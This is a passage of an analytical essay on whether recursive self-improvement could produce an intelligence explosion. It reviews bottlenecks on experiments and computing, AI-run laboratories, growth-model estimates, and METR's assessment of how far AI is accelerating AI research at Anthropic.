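In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) answer the objection that slow experiments would limit progress. They accept that some experiments can't be hurried, but argue that people often can't tell in advance which ones. For example, someone studying how a silicon crystal grows might find a tiny, quick experiment that gives the same information as waiting for the whole crystal to grow.

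Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument is that laboratories are unlikely to have reached the greatest possible speed of experiment. Laboratories today are short of good scientists, and it would be a coincidence if they had hit a second, unrelated limit at the same time. They expect that if the number of scientists doubled, some of the new ones would invent faster methods.

This is a good reason to think that experiments could go faster, but it doesn't show how much faster. The limit could be three times the current speed or a thousand times. They conclude that a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person might bring a thousand years of science in one year, but only if the speed of experiments doesn't become a significant factor, which is the point in dispute.

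The Wright brothers are an example in their favour. Mukunda contrasts them with Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful, but whose aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda takes this as evidence that feedback matters more than brilliance, but the wind tunnel was a clever way to get feedback without building and flying 200 aircraft.

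**Choosing better experiments.** Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. A cleverer experimenter needs ten:

1. Give each compound a different number, written with ten binary digits. There are 1,024 such numbers, which is enough.
2. Make ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on.
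3. Test all ten mixtures at the same time. Write 1 for each mixture that kills the bacterium and 0 for each that doesn't. The result is the number of the right compound.

The method fails if compounds interfere with each other or several work, so real experiments seldom allow savings this large. Genewein and colleagues also expect better hypotheses to reduce the number of experiments, and count this among the main forces that could offset the rising difficulty of research.

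**Running many experiments at once.** A laboratory could have tested all 1,000 compounds separately on the same day, given enough dishes. This saves time but not materials, and it doesn't help when each experiment depends on the last. A breeder who needs ten generations of mice can't get them sooner by adding cages.

People must check a simulation against reality, as Kelly says, but they don't have to repeat the whole check each time they use it. Once biologists knew how accurate AlphaFold was, they could often use its predictions in place of laboratory work. This works only for cases similar to those already tested, and nobody has a comparable simulation of a whole human body.

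**Better and cheaper measurements.** Amodei notes that the cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a few decades. He thinks research on ageing may most need a reliable early measure of how fast someone is ageing, so researchers don't have to wait decades to see who lives longer. But early measures can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors took irregular heartbeats after a heart attack as a sign of danger and gave patients drugs to suppress them. Researchers discovered that two of these drugs were harmful only by following patients in a trial and counting deaths. Patients on those two drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo.

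**Working online or through people.** A machine can write software, prove theorems, trade shares or persuade voters without a body. The system Amodei imagines has no body either, but it can order materials, operate laboratory equipment through a computer and tell people which experiments to run. Even the two-day scenario that Kelly attacked relied on ordinary laboratories and a delivery company. Machines could therefore affect the physical world a great deal without robots, although people would have to agree to do the work and would do it at human speed.

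Amdahl's law shows how valuable these methods would become. If experiments took 30% of a project's time and thinking now takes none, the project runs 3.3 times faster. Halving the experiment time as well makes the project 6.7 times faster, and cutting the experiment time to a tenth makes it 33 times faster. A very intelligent system would therefore have good reason to devote most of its effort to better experiments.

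### Laboratories run by AI

Engineers have been connecting software to laboratory robots for years. In 2020 a team at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days. A search program used the earlier results to choose each new set of experiments, and the robot found a mixture that produced hydrogen from water about six times as fast as the starting recipe. The team had chosen the ingredients and the goal, so the program only had to find good proportions.

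OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger test in February 2026. They wanted a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells, using a mixture of cell contents and chemicals. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory made and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. They tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. The companies said the best one cut the cost of making a test protein by 40% compared with the previous best method.

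This is real experimental work, but the task suited automation very well because the test protein glows, which let instruments measure the yield quickly. The companies reported results for only one protein, and people still prepared materials and improved the procedures. The system gained speed mostly by running about 6,000 tests per round, and it still had to wait for each round to finish before planning the next.

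Interpreting results can be harder than producing them, and a laboratory that misinterprets its results will only accumulate errors sooner by working faster. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic materials, had produced 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the automated analysis had often misidentified what was in the samples, and that the lab had made no new materials.

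Language models know a lot about laboratory procedures. Buntz reports that Claude scored 0.83 on a test of questions about them, against 0.79 for people. But carrying out a procedure also means dealing with problems such as a leaking tube or a cell culture that dies for no obvious reason. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Anthropic has opened a biology laboratory near San Francisco, where it is studying whether AI can operate laboratory robots with very little human help.

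### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, a little like the pattern that led biologists to CRISPR. Anthropic named the system ART.

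Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he told the New York Times that his group had found Claude's main contribution, the connection between the enzyme and an array of RNA molecules, more than a year earlier. The Insider reports that his group had also analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says its AI located by itself.

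The group hadn't published its findings, but Mestre had put drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes into Claude. He worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic denies this and says that it did not train Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists cannot access them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

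If Anthropic's account is right, the agents took 21 hours to find independently what a specialist group had already found. The company says such a search would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If it took six weeks, for example, the agents were 48 times faster. If Mestre's work did reach the model somehow, the agents deserve less credit for the idea.

In either case the search was the fast part. Nobody has yet shown what ART does or whether it can edit genes, and Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory experiments themselves. Amodei believes that CRISPR took 25 years to become a tool mostly because people were slow to see its use. If he is right and ART is useful, turning the pattern into a working tool should now take far less time. If it still takes many years of laboratory work, that would count against his forecast.

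### What general-purpose robots can do

Laboratory robots mostly handle standard plates in fixed positions. A general-purpose robot would have to cope with unfamiliar objects and rooms, and could take over much of the work people now do for machines. Genewein and colleagues say such physical interfaces will matter greatly, but leave predictions about robotics out of their paper.

Progress has been slower here than in mathematics. Noahpinion wrote in July 2026 that few people had expected AI to threaten the jobs of mathematicians before those of truck drivers, and noted that America had slightly more long-distance truckers than a decade earlier.

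Robots can do some physical jobs reliably for long periods. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had spent 11 months loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. The robots were repeating one task in a place arranged to suit it. The same month, Physical Intelligence, which trains general-purpose software for robots, reported that one robot had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and another had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

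Homes are harder because the tasks keep changing. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot. It planned to have human operators control Neo remotely for chores it hadn't learned. All these reports come from companies with robots or robot software to sell, and they are about a year old, so the best robots may now do better. None of them shows a robot that could do a technician's job for a week in an unfamiliar laboratory.

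Machines could direct large physical projects before such a robot exists, because people can carry out plans they don't understand. Wellerstein estimates that around 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, and most of them never knew they were helping to build a bomb. A machine that organised work on that scale would need money, legal authority or someone willing to act for it, and its factories would still take years to build.

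## Can machines that build better machines outrun these limits?

Many limits on a machine depend on its abilities. A better learner needs less text, a better experimenter needs fewer experiments, and a better engineer gets more computing out of the same power station. If AI systems help build better AI systems, and those help even more with the next ones, limits that look firm today might be overcome. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, for anything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work.

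Machines already help build better machines, but only in small ways. Whitfill and Wu (2025) mention in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand. He then left an AI agent to work on it for one night, and it found adjustments he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

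### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. In the passage Ord quotes, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

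Step 1 is a definition, so it doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. Step 2 is true of design, but someone also has to build and test the machine. Step 3 compares the machine with individual people, but thousands of people contribute to each new AI model. A machine slightly better than the best engineer might not match the whole team, though one that was far better and could be copied probably would.

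The gap is between steps 3 and 4, because "better" could mean only slightly better. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than the first. But if every successor is 10% better than the last, the 25th successor is more than ten times as good as the first machine. Good needed the further premise that the improvements don't shrink too fast, which he didn't argue for in this passage.

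### Chollet's objections

François Chollet disputed the argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He cited the No Free Lunch theorems to argue that all intelligence is specialised for particular problems. Yudkowsky replied the same year that human brains work well in many environments they did not evolve for, including the Moon. The theorems do not rule out such general ability in a world as regular as ours.

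Chollet also argued that a brain is only a small part of what makes a person capable. The rest comes from language, books, tools and other people, and most people with exceptional IQs achieve nothing exceptional. On this view, its surroundings would soon limit a cleverer machine, and only a whole civilisation could build something better than itself. Chollet is right that surroundings matter, but brains matter too. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn to do mathematics. An AI system would also be closer to a new civilisation than to a lone genius, because it starts with most of civilisation's written record and can run as thousands of copies.

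Chollet's most interesting argument is that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science, for example, produces computers and instruments that help scientists do more science, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet Chollet thought physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. That comparison requires a scale for progress, and there is no agreed one. The loop in science was also incomplete, because better physics did not produce more physicists or give them better brains. If research can produce researchers, the history of science is a less reliable guide to what would happen.

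### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made a more systematic case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not supplied the strong evidence it needs. He also gave reasons to expect progress to slow: good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources are finite, and exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance.

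Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth "a strong assumption". They expect friction to bend such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity. Supporters of an intelligence explosion can accept an S-curve, because they care about whether it flattens just above the human level or many orders of magnitude higher. The claim about linear gains also depends on the scale used to measure them, as with Elo ratings in chess.

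Thorstad's best-documented point is that ideas get harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But the same figures can also be used to support the opposite view. Over those roughly 40 years, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times while the research workforce doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of output. Whether progress speeds up or dies out when machines build better machines depends on that ratio.

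### A model of the loop

Ord reviews a growth model that makes the ratio precise. It comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how technology advances:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and represents the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β represents the fishing-out effect, in which people find the easy ideas first.

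With a fixed human staff, growth slows. If β is 0.4, doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by about 1.5. But the next doubling requires twice as much improvement, so it takes about a third longer than the last.

Now suppose AI can do the research as well as people can. The amount of labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

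rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Efficiency now helps twice, because more efficient AI also means more researchers. Growth accelerates if the exponent on A is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer. The table assumes fixed computing power and a first doubling that takes one year.

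| Exponent on A | Tenth doubling takes | Thousandfold gain after | Millionfold gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |

In the top row, efficiency becomes infinite after about 7.7 years. In the bottom row, it keeps growing forever, but more slowly than an exponential. Small differences in λ and β therefore determine whether efficiency explodes or improves steadily over a century.

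Ord points out that this is strictly a model of an efficiency explosion. The number of AI researchers keeps growing, but each stays about as good as a human one, with no improvement in the quality of their thinking. He considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on quality too. He also notes that even unlimited computing might not help in fields where nobody has a clean way to score answers (the Evaluation Problem).

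### What the estimates say

Nobody can observe λ and β separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If efficiency and research labour both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. If the ratio is above 1, efficiency growth accelerates once AI supplies the labour.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the ratio at 1.07. In its main estimate, the computing needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at the leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

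| Earlier estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times against growth in inputs | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

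Most of the central values are a little above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below it, so the estimates slightly favour acceleration but are far from establishing it. They also cover years when people did nearly all the research, and the ratio may change as the easier ideas run out.

Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion, which is that AI's capability must improve fast enough as well as its efficiency. By capability he means the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, which is not yet all of them. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, as Amdahl's law implies. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing has to cover more and more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

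He estimates capability using METR's time horizon. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. His estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, where the threshold is again 1. This is probably the weakest part of his paper, because it assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, and that real research resembles METR's tasks.

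Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the historical data are too noisy to support such an estimate. A firmer result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

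### The time one turn takes

In the model, efficiency can become infinite because improvement is continuous, with each tiny gain feeding back immediately. Real AI systems improve in steps, because somebody has to design, train and deploy each one before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

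Suppose each generation of machines takes exactly a month to build the next. Only 12 generations then fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements add up to a finite improvement, however large each one is. A vertical take-off, in which capability grows without bound in a finite time, needs infinitely many generations in that time, so the time per generation has to shrink towards zero.

The time each generation takes also has to shrink fast enough. If the generations take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they take two years in total. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, and 12,000 generations take about ten years. Ord proved that a vertical take-off happens if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one, which they can do even if each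 improvement is smaller than the last.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Suppose AIs do the research that keeps Moore's law going, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings ends after four years. But however fast the AIs think, they would still have to wait for new chip factories to be built.

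Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An agent can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, that kind of improvement soon runs out.

Suppose, in the case where each doubling is 13% shorter than the last, that each turn of the loop produces one doubling and takes at least a month. After about seven years and 18 turns, efficiency is 260,000 times its starting level and the loop has reached the one-month floor. Without the floor, efficiency would become infinite within the next eight months. With it, efficiency grows about 200-fold in that time and keeps doubling every month.

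Under Ord's correction, the progress curve never becomes vertical, but growth can still be very fast. He finds it plausible that progress would start at today's exponential rate, speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential once generation times stop falling, and finally level off. He also warns that this doesn't make the loop safe, because even a tenfold speed-up without an explosion would fit a decade of progress into each year.

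### Where an explosion would level off

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, the highest of which is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose a game from a bad enough position, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead.

The available matter and energy limit how much intelligence anyone could get. Our sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. Machines could spread to others, but the volume they could reach would grow at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth.

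The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of that chip. A very capable system could get past both limits by inventing a different kind of computer or algorithm, but only if it became capable enough to do so before reaching them.

Training data could also limit progress. Much of what people know is never written down, including physical skills and the details of particular situations, so a system might become brilliant at some things and stay poor at others. Finally, the process may stall early because the AI that started it has some weakness, or because the system becomes too large and complicated to improve.

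The lowest ceiling that applies determines how far an intelligence explosion can go. Ord therefore criticises the habit of assuming that an explosion would produce a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine. Different explosions might end at very different levels. His list also shows how little we can learn about the final level from the growth model, since its simple formula contains no ceiling.

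### Computing power for experiments

A shortage of chips slows AI research as a slow laboratory slows other sciences. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A company that added a million AI researchers but no chips might only have more experiments waiting to run.

How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Suppose the two inputs matter equally, and a laboratory increases its research labour a hundredfold without adding computing power for experiments. If σ is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could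 more than double it.

In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, if σ is above 1, growth accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, as in Ord's model. If σ is below 1, growth accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion by themselves.

They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries in those years. If computing is a good substitute for researchers, the companies should have bought much more computing per researcher, and they did. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

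But the leading models also grew enormously, so a realistic experiment needed far more computing than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

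The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Their second version also assumes that researchers don't get better at learning from small experiments. If AI researchers became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small-scale tests, they could make more progress with the same chips.

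Tadepalli's model leaves out this bottleneck. It counts only the computing that runs the AI researchers, and he says it doesn't describe how a shortage of computing for experiments or training could prevent an explosion. His 49% would presumably be lower if the model included such a shortage.

### McGrew's estimate

Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, argues that chips severely limit the loop. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports his interview with the No Priors podcast. In 2024, he says, the supply of chips and the networks connecting them, rather than the number of engineers, held OpenAI back. He rejects the idea that automating 90% of researchers' work makes progress ten times faster and automating 99% makes it a hundred times faster.

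He estimates that companies now make about 35% of the discoveries they could make with their chips if they used them optimally. Full automation might raise this to 90%, or about 2.6 times as many discoveries. He compares this gain to the step from GPT-4o to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Going from 90% to 99% would add only another tenth. Progress would then follow an S-curve until somebody built more data centres.

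McGrew knows how a leading laboratory works, but he now runs a manufacturing start-up, which gives him a commercial interest in the view that the physical world is the bottleneck. The 35% is his own judgement. His argument also assumes a fixed optimum. If "optimal" means the best that today's researchers could do with the chips, better researchers could exceed 100%. If it means the best that any intelligence could do, nobody knows the present figure, which could be far below 35%. And if AI finds more efficient algorithms, the same chips can run more experiments.

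His estimate is still useful because it is low enough to be proved wrong. It would be wrong if research sped up much more than 2.6 times with no extra computing.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation. Tadepalli describes how the company divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings and has published only totals, so outsiders can't check individual ratings.

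At that time Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are consistent, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Other evidence suggests that AI is better at the engineering than at the research itself. In a July 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and newer models have appeared since. According to The Decoder, Karpathy similarly doubts that the gains will carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

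The newest evidence comes from METR, an outside organization that studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic's models are now improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, it is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

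METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than the actual 2 times. Researchers at Anthropic still use the models mostly as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gives these polls very little weight, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company.

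There are good reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the general improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

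The estimates have risen quickly, however. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. The estimate then rose to about 1.7 for a later model and 1.9 once METR included unreleased models. Part of this rise comes from adding data, so it doesn't show exactly how fast research sped up during those weeks.

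Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress": capabilities must improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who took no part in her METR colleagues' study, reads their report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Her reading is reasonable given the central estimate, but much of METR's range lies below the twofold threshold.

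### What a doubling implies

A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI contributes to AI research, but much weaker evidence of an explosion, which requires each speed-up to cause another of similar size or larger. A single doubling also fits McGrew's account, in which the total gain stops at about 2.6 times. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but people disagree about whether it compounds.

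METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. METR says it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other parts.

Ord shows that nobody can tell from growth over a limited period, even a long one, whether a process will end in a vertical take-off, because slow growth can precede much faster growth, and vice versa. He recommends that companies also report their generation times, which would show how close the loop is to a floor on those times.

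In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects that using AI to build better AI will speed up engineering but leave the nature of the models much the same. He predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips. He thinks researchers who watch this happen mistake it for progress on everything else. If he is right, good research ideas will become the scarce input.

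Forecasters who have studied the same evidence still disagree, though less than their reputations suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Erdil, whose estimate from computer chess was the lowest in the table, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting a very fast take-off. Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
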